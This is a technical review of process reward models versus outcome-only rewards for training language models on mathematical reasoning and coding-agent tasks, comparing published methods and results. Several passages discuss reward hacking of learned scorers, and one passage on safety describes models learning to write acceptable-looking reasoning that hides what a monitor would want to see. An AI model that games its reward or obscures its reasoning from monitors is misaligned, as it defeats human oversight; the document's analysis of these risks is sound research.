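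These are much larger gains than earlier PRMs had shown, but they come from one model family and one set of problems. They are good evidence for adding progress rewards to outcome rewards. They don't show that progress is a better training signal than correctness, because the training runs don't include a PRM trained on correctness labels.

### Fresh rollouts during training

Kazemnejad and colleagues use no reward model. A language model can restart from any partial solution by rereading the text, so at each step of each training solution, their method has the current policy write nine continuations and takes the share that succeed as the value estimate. The continuations are used only for this estimate. Every token in a step receives the same advantage, which is the difference between consecutive value estimates, and the rest of the algorithm is ordinary PPO.

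Because these are the policy's own advantages, the average direction of the update is the same as with an outcome reward, and any improvement has to come from less noise around that average. *Rewarding Progress* makes this argument about VinePPO directly. It also reports that a separate prover gains much more in its theory and in a toy task with exact advantages, but it does not compare the two methods on real mathematics problems.

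Less noisy value estimates sped up training. Kazemnejad and colleagues kept all the settings they had tuned for PPO and changed only the value estimates. A 1.1-billion-parameter model then matched PPO's best accuracy in a ninth of the updates and a third of the time, and a 7-billion-parameter model did so in about a third of the updates and two thirds of the time. Training time fell less than the number of updates because each update was up to five times slower for the small model and twice as slow for the large one. The method also beat GRPO on GSM8K and MATH.

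The researchers also checked the value network that PPO normally relies on against estimates from 256 rollouts per step. Given five candidate next steps from the same point, the network picked the best one barely more often than chance for most of training. Its errors grew towards the end of a solution, where the text is less like the training data. The network was well trained by the usual measure of fit, with explained variance between 0.7 and 0.9. Even so, it often rated hopeless partial solutions as promising and vice versa, and it was almost useless for comparing steps, which is what calculating an advantage requires.

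### Conditional reward modeling

A PRM that scores steps one by one can give high scores throughout a solution that ends in a wrong answer. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, tie the two together with the chain rule of probability. They call the method conditional reward modeling. It assumes that every failed solution has a first step z at which it enters a "wrong state", from which it can no longer reach the right answer, and that a successful solution has no such step. The network predicts

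h(t) = Pr(z = t | z ≥ t),

the probability that step t is the fatal one, given that no earlier step was. The probability that the solution is still sound after t steps is then

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) (1 − h(2)) … (1 − h(t)),

and the reward for step t is

r_t = log S(t) − log S(t − 1) = log(1 − h(t)).

The rewards in a solution of T steps add up to log S(T), the logarithm of the predicted probability that the final answer is right. If h is 0.05, 0.5 and 0.1 over three steps, the rewards are −0.05, −0.69 and −0.11, and S(3) is 0.43. Training raises S(T) for successful solutions and lowers it for failed ones, where it also raises the predicted probability of a fatal error at the labelled step.

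Zhang and colleagues trained the model and the baselines on the Math-Shepherd data. The table shows accuracy on the 500-problem MATH test set, with one column for each policy.

| Reward model | Best of 128 | Beam search, 100 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome model | 49.2% | 58.1% |
| Ordinary PRM | 54.6% | 58.0% |
| PQM (learns to rank steps) | 55.8% | 58.8% |
| IPRM (learns step rewards from outcomes) | 53.0% | 47.5% |
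| Conditional reward model | 56.6% | 63.0% |

On 500 problems the standard error is about two points, so the lead in best-of-N selection could be due to chance. With only eight samples, the ordinary PRM scored higher, 54.2% to 53.0%. The lead in beam search is more convincing because it is larger and averages three runs. In reinforcement learning, the model was reportedly less prone to reward hacking than the alternatives and worked as well as training on verified answers.

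r_t is not an advantage, despite its link to the outcome. It can never be positive, because 1 − h(t) is at most 1. In the earlier example, factoring the sum could earn at most zero, the same as restating the task, and the recheck could not recover the reward lost through the wrong addition. S(t) is only the probability that no fatal error has occurred so far, although Zhang and colleagues treat it as the likelihood of eventually reaching the right answer. Before the first step, S is 1 even for a policy that solves the problem 40% of the time. The formula is the break-and-repair model of Gan and colleagues with the chance of repair set to zero, and S(T) is a product of step scores, like the one Lightman and colleagues used. The method is better understood as a consistent way to score correctness, with labels derived from success rates.

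The derivation relies on potential-based reward shaping, a theorem that adding differences of a potential function to a reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The theorem assumes that the original reward is kept. Zhang and colleagues present the method as a way to train without verified answers. Without those answers, the policy maximises the network's own estimate S(T), and the theorem does not correct errors in that estimate.

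### How noisy the estimates are

Rollout labels are estimates from small samples. With n rollouts and a true success rate p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 0.18 for eight rollouts and p = 0.5. An advantage is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard error is larger, about 0.25. Using fifty rollouts at each point reduces that to 0.10.

Most advantages are smaller than this. In the worked example, three of the six steps have advantages of 0.05 or zero, and eight rollouts could not distinguish them from one another. If a step has no effect and the success rate is 0.5 both before and after it, two sets of eight rollouts will still differ by 0.25 or more about 45% of the time. Measuring an advantage of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.025 would take 800 rollouts at each point.

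The noise shrinks when success is nearly certain or nearly impossible, which may make some published figures look better. Kazemnejad and colleagues report that 70 to 90% of their nine-rollout estimates fall within 0.05 of the reference value. At a true success rate of 0.45, an estimate is that close only when exactly four of the nine rollouts succeed, which happens 26% of the time. The overall figure can therefore be so high only if most steps have success rates near 0 or 1, where the outcome is already nearly settled.

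This kind of noise mostly increases the compute that training needs. The errors average to zero, and they partly cancel within a solution because the same estimate is used for the end of one step and the start of the next, so if one step gets too much credit, the next gets too little. VinePPO worked with few rollouts, though its accuracy improved as the number rose from one to three to nine. A PRM also averages out errors across similar steps in its training data. *Rewarding Progress* found that with a small sampling budget, it was better to sample more solutions with few rollouts each, and that more rollouts per prefix helped only when the budget was large. The errors don't average out in this way for someone who wants to know which step mattered in one particular solution, and eight rollouts are far too few for that.

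Hard labels become less informative with more rollouts, because a wrong step has more chances to produce one lucky success. *Math-Shepherd* compared its labels with human judgements on 160 steps. The hard labels were 86% accurate with four rollouts from a 70-billion-parameter completer and became less accurate with more, while the soft labels kept getting closer to the human ones.

### When the completing model recovers

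A wrong step can get a good label because the completer corrects it or reaches the right answer through further bad reasoning. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* gives this as the reason PRMs trained on rollout labels were worse at finding errors than PRMs trained on human labels or on a judging model's labels. It proposes consensus filtering, which keeps a solution only if the rollouts and a judging model place the error at the same step. About 40% of 860,000 samples passed the filter. A PRM trained on them did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The three PRMs hardly differed in best-of-N selection.

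How far this counts against the view depends on what the labels are for. ProcessBench tests for correctness, so a perfect estimator of success rates could score poorly on it. The filter also removes many of the cases in which rewarding progress would differ from rewarding correctness, such as a mistake that the completer repairs or a true statement that leads it into a dead end. Filtering should improve error detection, but there is no particular reason to expect it to improve estimates of advantage.

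Rewarding the change in value at each step solves part of the problem. The wrong addition in the example has a value of 0.50 but an advantage of −0.40, so a policy rewarded by advantage would learn to avoid it. A completer that always recovered from the mistake would give it an advantage of zero, and the reward would not discourage the policy from making it. This is the same problem as with the overly strong prover. Better completers can therefore produce worse labels for catching mistakes, at least on problems that are easy for them.

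### Whose chance of success

Because value depends on the policy, labels from one model's rollouts may not hold for another, and even the sign of a step's advantage can change. For example, rewriting a counting problem in terms of polynomials may help a strong model that knows the technique and derail a weak one that doesn't, so a label that is correct for one would be wrong for training the other. According to Zhang, a PRM's score also remains a proxy until someone checks it against actual continuations or interventions.

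The quality of a completer's labels depends on its familiarity with the questions as well as its general ability. When *Math-Shepherd* trained a completer on data that excluded the questions under test, the completer's labels agreed markedly less well with human judgement. The policy also changes as it learns. Before reinforcement learning, the paper's PRM chose answers more accurately than a majority vote on MATH (37.3% versus 35.1%), but afterwards it chose less accurately (41.1% versus 42.3%). *Math-Shepherd* concludes that the original reward model was no longer good enough to supervise the stronger policy. Outdated success rates could explain this, but the policy had also trained against the same PRM, so its remaining errors may have been ones that the PRM couldn't detect.

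In *Rewarding Progress*, however, a small prover stayed fixed while the policies improved beyond it, and it still helped their training, so a mismatch between models evidently doesn't make the labels useless. Labels from another model's rollouts measure that model's progress, and they help as long as the two models mostly agree on which steps are useful, which is what the second term of the bound expresses. Nobody can tell from the labels alone when that agreement has broken down. *Rewarding Progress* suggests updating the prover during training but does not test this. VinePPO avoids the problem by generating new rollouts at every update, which takes more compute.

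That solution depends on being able to go back to the step. For a written proof, feeding the text to the model again is enough. An agent that has sent an email or changed a database can't return to the earlier state by rereading its transcript. Zhang notes that one can still identify an action's effect from logged runs, but only if the runs are compared from matching states, nothing outside those states influenced both the choice of action and the outcome, and the agent had some chance of choosing either action.

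## The view that only the final outcome should be rewarded

Estimating what a step contributes takes either many rollouts or a trained scorer, and both can be wrong. Proponents of outcome rewards would skip the estimate. They argue that if a program can check the final answer, training should reward a correct answer and nothing else. The check is hard to fake, needs no step labels and usually takes little compute. Proponents can claim that the reward doesn't need to track each step's contribution, because over many attempts, useful steps turn up more often in successes than in failures.

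### DeepSeek-R1

The best-known case for this view comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained from a 671-billion-parameter base model by reinforcement learning alone. On problems in mathematics, code and logic, its reward was the sum of two equally weighted scores. One was for a correct answer, checked by comparing it with the known result or by running code against test cases. The other was for putting the reasoning between the prescribed tags, and neither score depended directly on what the reasoning said.

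Training used GRPO with 16 attempts per question. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The solutions grew longer, and the model began to check and revise its own work without being shown examples. Guo and colleagues suspect that human patterns of reasoning limit what a model can discover. A PRM trained on human judgements would presumably impose a similar limit.

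They tried PRMs early in the project and list three problems:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to determine whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling doesn't scale.
- Using a learned PRM in training "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more computing and complicates the process.

They grant that PRMs are good at ranking finished answers and can help guided search, but in their reinforcement learning experiments the benefit was small compared with the extra computing. They also caution that their failure doesn't show that the approach can't work. They give no figures for these experiments in their discussion, so it is hard to tell how close the benefit came to justifying the extra computing.

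The objection about reward hacking applies to learned outcome models as well as PRMs. Guo and colleagues avoided both on reasoning tasks, and the hacking they document involved a reward model that scored general responses for helpfulness. In the last stage of training the final DeepSeek-R1 model, they used such preference rewards for only 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to hacking. This is evidence against using learned scorers in long training runs, whether they score reasoning steps or whole answers. It isn't evidence against VinePPO, which computes its step rewards from fresh rollouts and the same answer check that DeepSeek used.

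The success of outcome rewards also depended on the starting model. Similar training on two smaller models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, produced no meaningful improvement on AIME problems, and their longer responses became repetitive. But a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics reached 22.3%, so size was not the only factor. An outcome reward can only reinforce successes that the policy already produces occasionally.

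### Step rewards that failed on deductive problems

*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Liu, Dhole and colleagues, 2025) reports failures with step rewards on tasks that seem well suited to them. Its GraphLA dataset consists of word problems about 15 food prices linked by linear equations. The model must follow a chain of 5 to 14 equations to find one price. In half of the problems, a missing equation breaks the chain, and the right answer is "Unknown". In the GraphLI dataset, the model must decide whether a conclusion follows from a chain of logical implications, and in about half of the problems it does not.

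The researchers tried many process reward designs on three Qwen models with 0.6, 1.7 and 3 billion parameters. They split the reasoning into steps at sentence ends, at line breaks or at tags the model wrote around each step. In some runs the outcome reward applied only to the answer and a process reward to the reasoning, while in others the reasoning received a weighted mix of both. The step scores came from a judging model, from a rule that compared intermediate values with the true ones, or from heuristics based on entropy (how uncertain the model is about its next token). None of these provided a useful learning signal for any model on either dataset. The appendix that reports this gives no scores, so readers can't tell whether the step rewards did harm or had no effect.

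The failure of the rule-based scores is the most informative. A rule that compares numbers has no learned weaknesses for a policy to exploit, so hacking, the usual worry with neural scorers, can't explain the failure. One possible explanation is that many of the prices in a problem are irrelevant to the question, so a policy can compute them correctly without getting closer to the answer. Correctness rewards have this weakness in general. Liu, Dhole and colleagues do not test this explanation.

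Their results don't favour outcome rewards either. The table shows accuracy after three kinds of training, none of which scores individual steps.

| Training | GraphLA: 0.6B | 1.7B | 3B | GraphLI: 0.6B | 1.7B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with outcome rewards | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 61.0% | 78.3% | 50.3% |
| The same, after training on easier problems | 50.0% | 97.1% | 94.1% | 87.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
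| GRPO with a correct solution added to each group | 60.6% | 99.3% | 65.7% | 83.0% | 86.0% | 78.3% |

On GraphLA, ordinary GRPO trained all three models to answer "Unknown" every time, which is right for half of the problems. Once a policy does this, its attempts at a given problem are either all right or all wrong, so the group provides no learning signal apart from a length penalty. The program checked every answer correctly, but the models still received half the available reward without reasoning.

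Adding a correct solution to each group prevents this. If the policy's five attempts all fail, the added solution gets an advantage of +2.24 and each failure gets −0.45. This method, called ANCHOR, doesn't score steps, but it gives the model a complete example of good reasoning. Another method is to train on easier problems first, which requires no such example during reinforcement learning. Outcome rewards were then enough for two of the three models on GraphLA. But the easier problems had to be easy enough. The 3-billion-parameter model learned the task when they had five prices but learned nothing when they had eight.

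### What the theory proves

One number per attempt seems to carry much less information than one number per step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that under some conditions the disadvantage is modest. They consider a fixed dataset of n attempts, each with H steps and a known total reward R. They fit a step reward function r̂ whose sums match the totals, by minimising

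Σ ( r̂(s₁, a₁) + … + r̂(s_H, a_H) − R )²

over the dataset. The fitted function then fills in the missing step rewards, and any algorithm that needs step rewards can use the result. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimated performance of a policy π is at most of the order of

H^(3/2) · √( C · log(|𝓡| / δ) / n ).

Here |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be the true one. C, which measures coverage, is the largest ratio, over all states and steps, of how often π takes a step in a state to how often the policy that produced the data did. If C stays moderate, longer attempts require more data, but not exponentially more.

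This is surprising because r̂ could match every total while overrating one step and underrating another. The proof relies on many routes leading to the same state and many continuations leaving it. The errors before and after that state can cancel in every combination only if all the routes into it have nearly the same error. A new policy that recombines these routes and continuations will therefore also have a small total error.

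In a written solution, however, the state is all of the text so far, so no two routes lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for token-level training of language models, where covering every state and step essentially means covering every complete solution. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to write each of 20 particular steps, C is at least 2²⁰, or about a million. The theorem therefore gives a much weaker guarantee for language models than for a robot that can reach the same position by several paths. It also assumes that step rewards add up to the outcome. Correctness labels don't add up this way, so the theorem doesn't show that they are redundant.

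The paper also compares two ways of making step rewards from rollouts. If the reward is the advantage under any fixed policy, the best policy is the same as under the outcome reward. If the reward is the action value, the best policy can be different. For example, suppose an agent takes two actions. Route A succeeds 60% of the time whatever the agent does next. Route B always succeeds if the second action is right, but the reference policy takes that action only 10% of the time and otherwise fails. The action values add up to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 on route A and 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 on the successful version of route B, so this reward favours the worse route. Advantages subtract the value before each action, which leaves 0.6 − V for route A and 1.0 − V for route B, where V is the value at the start. (The two rewards favour different choices only when training adds them up over several steps.)

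This result partly supports both sides. Exact advantages are safe to use as step rewards, but they lead to the same best policy as the outcome reward, so any benefit has to come from faster or more reliable learning.

The theorem about fixed datasets does not cover the usual case in reinforcement learning, where a policy gathers its own data. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) show that outcome rewards can also suffice in this case, and that the number of attempts needed grows as H³ and in proportion to a related measure of coverage. But they also construct a two-step problem in which outcome rewards require exponentially more attempts than step rewards as the number of reward parameters grows. The problem is artificial, but it rules out any general claim that step rewards save at most a modest amount of data.

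### Step credit inside GRPO

Outcome-only GRPO assigns credit less uniformly than its formula suggests. Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, note that several attempts in a group may begin with the same tokens. These attempts share the model's parameters, so the updates for those tokens add up.

In the earlier group of ten attempts with four successes, each token in a right attempt gets +1.22 and each token in a wrong one gets −0.82. If three attempts share an opening line and two of them succeed, each token in that line gets a total of 1.22 + 1.22 − 0.82, or about 1.63, which averages 0.54 per attempt. Treating the line as a step whose reward is its success rate, 0.67, then subtracting the group mean of 0.40 and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.49, also gives 0.54. The three attempts serve as rollouts from the shared opening. Sullivan and Koller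 prove that the two calculations give the same objective for the whole group if training averages over all tokens in the group and makes one update per batch.

The implicit step reward is closer to value than to advantage. It compares the success rate after the shared text with the success rate at the start of the problem, not with the rate just before the step. If several attempts share a useful line followed by an idle one, both lines get the same credit. Once an attempt no longer matches any other token for token, every remaining token gets the plain outcome advantage. In the multiples-of-3 example, the wrong addition still gets +1.22 if no other attempt shares its text.

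Sullivan and Koller report that shared openings were common in their training runs. They also argue that the implicit rewards are flawed because the weight of a shared passage depends on how many attempts happen to contain it. Correcting for this improved results on reasoning tests and reached peak performance about twice as fast, with almost no extra computation. These gains are a good practical reason to take the implicit step credit seriously. But the equivalence only redescribes the same algorithm, so it can't add information that the outcomes lack.

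### Errors that outcome rewards leave alone

Giving every step equal credit causes two problems, and more data solves only one of them. The first is that idle steps get undeserved credit, which largely cancels over many attempts and so slows training without biasing it. The second is that outcome training doesn't discourage false statements that never affect the answer, even with unlimited data, because their true advantage is zero. This fits the result of Uesato and colleagues, whose outcome-trained model made more reasoning errors than the imitation model at nearly the same answer accuracy.

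Proponents can reply that outcome training teaches models to judge steps. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to check its own work, and Uesato and colleagues' outcome model agreed with human step labels more often than with the outcome labels it had trained on. This is a good reply for mistakes that lead to wrong answers, but it is less convincing for harmless ones, since correcting them doesn't increase the reward.

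DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, which the answer check did not penalize. For the later DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues added a reward for the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language, and accepted a slight loss of performance. So even this project rewarded a feature of the reasoning text, though to make it more readable and not because the feature contributed to the answer.

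A separate argument for not grading the reasoning is about safety. People can monitor a model by reading its reasoning for signs of cheating or harmful plans. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing its behaviour, which makes the reasoning less useful for monitoring. An accurate PRM doesn't remove this concern, because a model can write correct steps and leave out the considerations a monitor would want to see. In DeepSeek-R1's training, the helpfulness model scored only the final summary, to limit interference with the reasoning, but the safety model scored the reasoning as well.

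### Tasks without a checkable answer

The case for outcome rewards is strongest when answers can be checked easily and reliably. Guo and colleagues found that fixed rules were robust against reward hacking, as was a language model that compares the answer with a known correct one. The comparison works well for answers of a phrase or a sentence but much less well for long or open-ended writing, where several answers may be good. For tasks without a reliable signal, they used human-written examples and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps. They describe scaling up reinforcement learning on such tasks as an open problem.

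A PRM doesn't automatically solve this problem, because rollout labels need the same answer check, and a judging model that can't reliably grade a finished essay may not grade its paragraphs any better. Step scores have a clearer advantage when people can recognise a bad step but can't easily check the result, such as when an agent takes an unauthorised action during a long task.

Checks can also be too slow. Guo and colleagues did not apply large-scale reinforcement learning extensively to software engineering because evaluating each attempt took too long. DeepSeek-R1 improved little over its predecessor on those tasks. A step score that arrives before the tests finish could be useful there even if it is less accurate than the tests, as long as the policy can't easily exploit the score's errors.

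## Whether a step's contribution can be read from its text

A step score can replace rollouts or slow tests only if a model can infer the score from the text. A step's advantage also depends on what the policy would otherwise have written, which is not in the PRM's input, so no score based on the text alone can be correct for every policy.

A PRM trained on one policy's rollouts can partly avoid this problem by learning what that policy usually does next. Experiments are needed to determine how much of a step's contribution it can then recover.

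### Finding the steps that matter

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) compared the measured importance of steps with the importance other models attributed to them. Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters each wrote ten solutions to 180 mathematics problems, from grade-school exercises to recent competition questions. The researchers split the solutions at blank lines and had the model that wrote each solution generate 50 continuations from every step.

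The main measure is self-advantage, which is how much a step changes the probability that the policy ends with the same answer as the original solution. This is the ordinary advantage if that answer is right, but if it is wrong, self-advantage measures how far the step moved the policy towards that wrong answer.

Even with fifty rollouts at each of two neighbouring points, a comparison reliably detects only differences of about 0.28 or more. Du and colleagues therefore pooled rollouts across steps using changepoint detection, which assumes that the value stays level for a stretch of steps and then jumps. An algorithm divides the steps into the level stretches that best fit the data, with a penalty for each extra jump. The researchers set the penalty so that at most 2% of simulated solutions with a constant value showed any jump. A level stretch of 25 steps provides 1,250 rollouts, enough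 to estimate its value closely.

They called a step consequential if there was at least a 95% probability that the value jumped there by more than 0.1 in either direction, and if the jump could be placed at exactly that step. To check these labels, they randomly split the rollouts in half. Of the steps selected using one half, 97 to 99% passed again on the other. When they tested each step separately instead, only 10 to 36% passed again.

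Only 1.8% of the steps in the smallest model's solutions were consequential. The share was about 0.5% with the model's thinking mode on, in which it explores at length before answering. This fits Kazemnejad and colleagues' finding that most steps have little or no advantage.

One solution to a geometry problem contains two similar-sounding self-checks. In one, the model wonders whether it "made an error in the problem setup", and its chance of reaching its final, correct answer does not change. In the other, it wonders whether the error "is in the coordinate assignment for point A". This check uncovers a sign error and raises that chance from about 52% to about 94%.

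Du and colleagues consider the two checks indistinguishable from the text alone, which seems too strong. The second check names a specific place to look, and a reader who worked through the coordinates would find the sign error there. But to judge how much the check contributed, the reader would also need to know that the policy had only about an even chance of reaching the answer without it, and the solution doesn't include that figure.

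Reasoning can also look like deliberation when it no longer affects the answer. The researchers gave the smallest model, in thinking mode, 100 online posts and asked whether each author was in the wrong. In 58% of its responses, at least one step was consequential. When they added a sentence saying that an expert thought the author was not in the wrong, the share fell to 15%, and the model agreed with the expert 95% of the time. It still wrote about 16 steps per response, down from 19.

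### How rare consequential steps are

The 2% figure probably understates how many steps matter. In simulations, the method found only about half of the jumps of 0.15 and three quarters of the jumps of 0.2. It also discarded about a quarter of the jumps that were large enough, because the data weren't sufficient to place them at a single step. When the value climbs evenly over ten steps, the method also often assigns the credit to one step, even though no single step produced the rise.

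Part of the rarity follows from the definition of advantage. Du and colleagues prove that

A(s, a) = (1 − π(a | s)) · [ Q(s, a) − Q̄(s, not a) ],

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy writes step a, and Q̄(s, not a) is the average action value of the other steps it might write. The term in square brackets is the loss from writing something else. If the policy writes a step 90% of the time, the step's advantage can't exceed 0.1, even if every alternative leads to certain failure. A routine but indispensable step can therefore never count as consequential. The result doesn't mean that the other 98% of steps could be replaced with anything at all, only that the policy was unlikely to do much worse or better at those points.

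(In practice, applying the formula requires deciding when two differently worded steps are the same step. Du and colleagues did not test this measure for that reason.)

### How well models pick these steps out

Du and colleagues then tested whether other models could find the consequential steps. They gave each model the problem, the correct answer, the whole solution and the step in question. Four untrained judges, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, estimated the step's advantage on a scale from −1 to 1. They also trained four critics, built on the same models, to predict the value after each step from the rollout data, and took the differences between consecutive predictions.

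Only about 2% of steps are consequential, so a model that called every step unimportant would be right about 98% of the time, and accuracy would be uninformative. The researchers instead ranked the steps by predicted importance and looked at how many consequential ones were near the top. When the top-ranked steps are selected, precision is the share of them that are consequential, and recall is the share of all consequential steps that they include. Selecting more steps raises recall and usually lowers precision. The area under the precision-recall curve averages precision across levels of recall. It is 1 if every consequential step ranks above every inconsequential one, and about 0.02 for a random ranking, which matches the share of steps that are consequential.

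No model could be expected to score 1, because the labels are estimates. To find a realistic upper limit, the researchers ranked the steps by advantages measured with half of the rollouts and compared this ranking with labels from the other half. This noise ceiling is roughly the score that a repeat of the measurement would get. A model that knew the exact advantages could beat it, because each half contains only 25 rollouts per step.

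The best judge, with 27 billion parameters, scored 0.065, about a ninth of the ceiling on problems from the datasets the critics had trained on. When judges estimated the value before and after the step, the difference between their estimates did no better than chance at any model size. The trained critics did better, but their advantage was much larger on solutions that ended in a wrong answer.

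| | Wrong final answer | Right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve, random ranking | about 0.02 | about 0.02 |
| Area under the curve, trained critics | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Area under the curve, noise ceiling | about 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |
| Precision in the top 0.5% of steps, trained critics | 0.55–0.60 | 0.08–0.16 |
| Precision in the top 0.5% of steps, noise ceiling | 0.61–0.62 | 0.72 |

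For example, the top 0.5% of 1,000 steps is five steps. If the steps come from solutions with wrong answers, about three of the five would be consequential, which is close to the best that the data allow. If they come from solutions with right answers, fewer than one would be.

Critics may do better on wrong answers because the step that announces the final answer is often consequential in those solutions, and a critic can recognise such a step without understanding the reasoning. The step matters because the model seems to produce the wrong answer at the very end instead of building up to it. Du and colleagues also suggest that obvious mistakes may be easier to spot than the insight that leads to a right answer.

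The researchers note that the smallest critic did about as well as the largest, and suggest that the text may contain little usable information about advantage. The small amount of training data could also explain this, since the critics trained on solutions to at most 150 different problems, whereas the human labels in PRM800K cover 12,000. Size did help when the researchers trained critics to predict the chance of a correct answer. The area under the curve rose from 0.028 for the smallest critic to 0.092 for the largest, with random ranking at about 0.005 and the ceiling at 0.60. So the text holds at least some information that small critics miss, although even the largest recovered only a fraction of what the rollouts showed.

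### The effect of one action by a coding agent

For agents, He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, define a step's contribution as the effect of changing one action while the earlier history stays fixed:

θ_t(a, a′) = E[ Y(a′) − Y(a) | τ_{1:t−1} ].

Here τ_{1:t−1} is everything that happened before step t, and Y(a) is the outcome if the agent takes action a at step t and then continues as usual. If the log is complete and the environment is repeatable, then given τ_{1:t−1}, only the randomness in the model's sampling determines the next action, so comparing continuations after different actions gives the causal effect without hidden confounders.

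The comparison also requires the agent to vary its choice, but at five of the ten points the researchers probed, the agent took the same action every time. At such points, their method substitutes another action, actually runs it and lets the agent continue from the result.

The agent, Codex running GPT-5.5, had to read a bug report and find the files that a repair would have to change. The outcome was the share of the right files it named. The researchers replayed eight continuations from each of 190 points across 38 tasks. Only 5.3% of the estimated effects were significant at the 5% level, about what chance alone would produce. None remained significant after a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 10%.

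This is weak evidence that actions don't matter, because eight continuations can reveal only very large effects. If the outcome were simply success or failure, a single effect among 190 would survive the correction on its own, using an exact test, only if the action changed the count from zero successes in eight to eight in eight. The points were also spread evenly, five to a run, so most of the estimates cover several actions instead of one.

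He and colleagues argue that more replays would not solve the problem, because uncertainty depends mainly on the task. The task explained 64% of the remaining differences in how much outcomes varied between replays, compared with 20% expected by chance, while the step's position and the type of tool explained almost nothing. This shows that some tasks are uncertain throughout and others are not, but a single action could still be decisive within an uncertain task. They describe their result as a limit on what they could measure at a feasible cost.

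The visible content of an action is a poor guide to its effect. A search that returns nothing adds no information to the agent's context, but it may lead the agent to abandon the right directory. Opening a long file adds thousands of tokens but may not affect anything the agent does afterwards. A PRM that gives more credit to actions with longer or more relevant output would be wrong in both cases.

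### Why later events bias the estimate

Du and colleagues' judges saw the whole solution and the correct answer, which is more than a PRM usually sees. This extra information should help a judge recognise mistakes, but it can distort the judge's estimate of what one step contributed.

Suppose an agent is looking for a faulty file. The file has an obvious name in half of the tasks that look the same so far, but the agent has not yet seen the name. The agent randomly makes either a useful or a useless search. It later opens the file if the search was useful or the name is obvious. After opening the file, it gives the right final answer 90% of the time if the name is obvious and 50% of the time if it isn't. If it never opens the file, it fails.

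After a useful search, the agent always finds the file and succeeds in 70% of runs, the average of 90% and 50%. After a useless search, it succeeds only when the name is obvious, so its success rate is 45%. The useful search therefore raises the chance of success by 25 percentage points.

Now suppose a judge considers only runs in which the agent later opened the file. The success rate is still 70% after a useful search, but it is 90% after a useless one, because the agent can then have reached the file only if the name was obvious. The useful search now appears to do harm. Opening the file depends on both the search and whether the name was obvious, and selecting on a common effect creates a misleading association between its causes, which statisticians call collider bias.

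He and colleagues tested whether judges are sensitive to later events. The same judging model chose the step to blame in 70 runs, once after seeing the entire run and its outcome, and once after seeing only the first 60% of the run, without the outcome. Seeing the rest moved the chosen step later in 59 runs and left it unchanged in ten. On average, the chosen step moved from 21% to 75% of the way through the run. Two other judging models showed similar shifts on a smaller set of runs.

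Part of the shift occurs because a judge can't choose a step in the last 40% of the run without seeing that part. If a judge chose at random from the visible steps, showing it the whole run would move its choice later by 20 percentage points on average. If it always chose the last visible step, its choice would move by 40 points. The observed shift of 54 points is larger than either, so the extra information must also have changed the kind of step the judge chose.

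It is less clear that the later choice was worse. Some decisive errors do occur late, and a judge that sees the whole run has a better chance of finding them. The experiment also showed the judge the later steps and the outcome together, so it can't separate their effects. He and colleagues had no reliable measurement of which step was to blame, since none of their estimated effects survived correction. But in complete runs, 90% of the steps the judge chose had opened or revealed one of the files to be found, compared with 41% of all steps. The judge seems to have looked for steps that were relevant to the answer, which is easier than working out which step changed the result.

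A PRM that reads only the problem and the steps so far does not have this bias when it scores a step, but it can learn the bias from its labels. He et al. apply their criticism too broadly when they extend it to labels from completed attempts in general, including rollout labels. The average outcome of many continuations from the same point is an unbiased estimate of the value there, and they use this estimate themselves. Their criticism applies better to a judging model that reads a finished solution and decides which steps were important. It matters less for correctness labels, because whether a step is valid doesn't depend on what comes after it.

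### What the scores respond to

Unlike Du and colleagues or He and colleagues, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested PRMs built for selection or training. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, they changed the input and observed how the scores changed. They used a PRM's score for the last step as its score for the whole solution, so their results concern complete solutions, not the contribution of single steps.

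Some tests removed the question, replaced it with another from the dataset, or changed its numbers. Others removed the first half of the solution, the second half, or everything except the final answer. Removing the question changed the scores least. Changing its numbers had a larger effect, especially on grade-school problems, and leaving only the final answer also changed the scores substantially.

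The table shows how these changes affected best-of-N selection, averaged over four mathematical test sets. The Skywork PRM has 1.5 billion parameters and chose among 16 solutions generated by a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The Llama PRM has 8 billion parameters and chose among 8 solutions generated by a much weaker general model.

| What the PRM saw | Skywork PRM | Llama PRM |
|---|---|---|
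| No selection by a PRM | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Question and full solution | 66.5% | 33.0% |
| Full solution without the question | 66.1% | 31.1% |
| Question and second half of the solution | 65.5% | 30.8% |
| Question and first half of the solution | 64.6% | 29.7% |
| Wrong question and full solution | 65.4% | 23.2% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models' scores depend on whether a solution is coherent and complete, and depend little on whether it solves the problem. Removing the question caused a small loss in absolute terms, but for the Skywork PRM the whole benefit of selection was only 2.1 percentage points. For both PRMs, removing the question reduced the benefit of selection by about a fifth.

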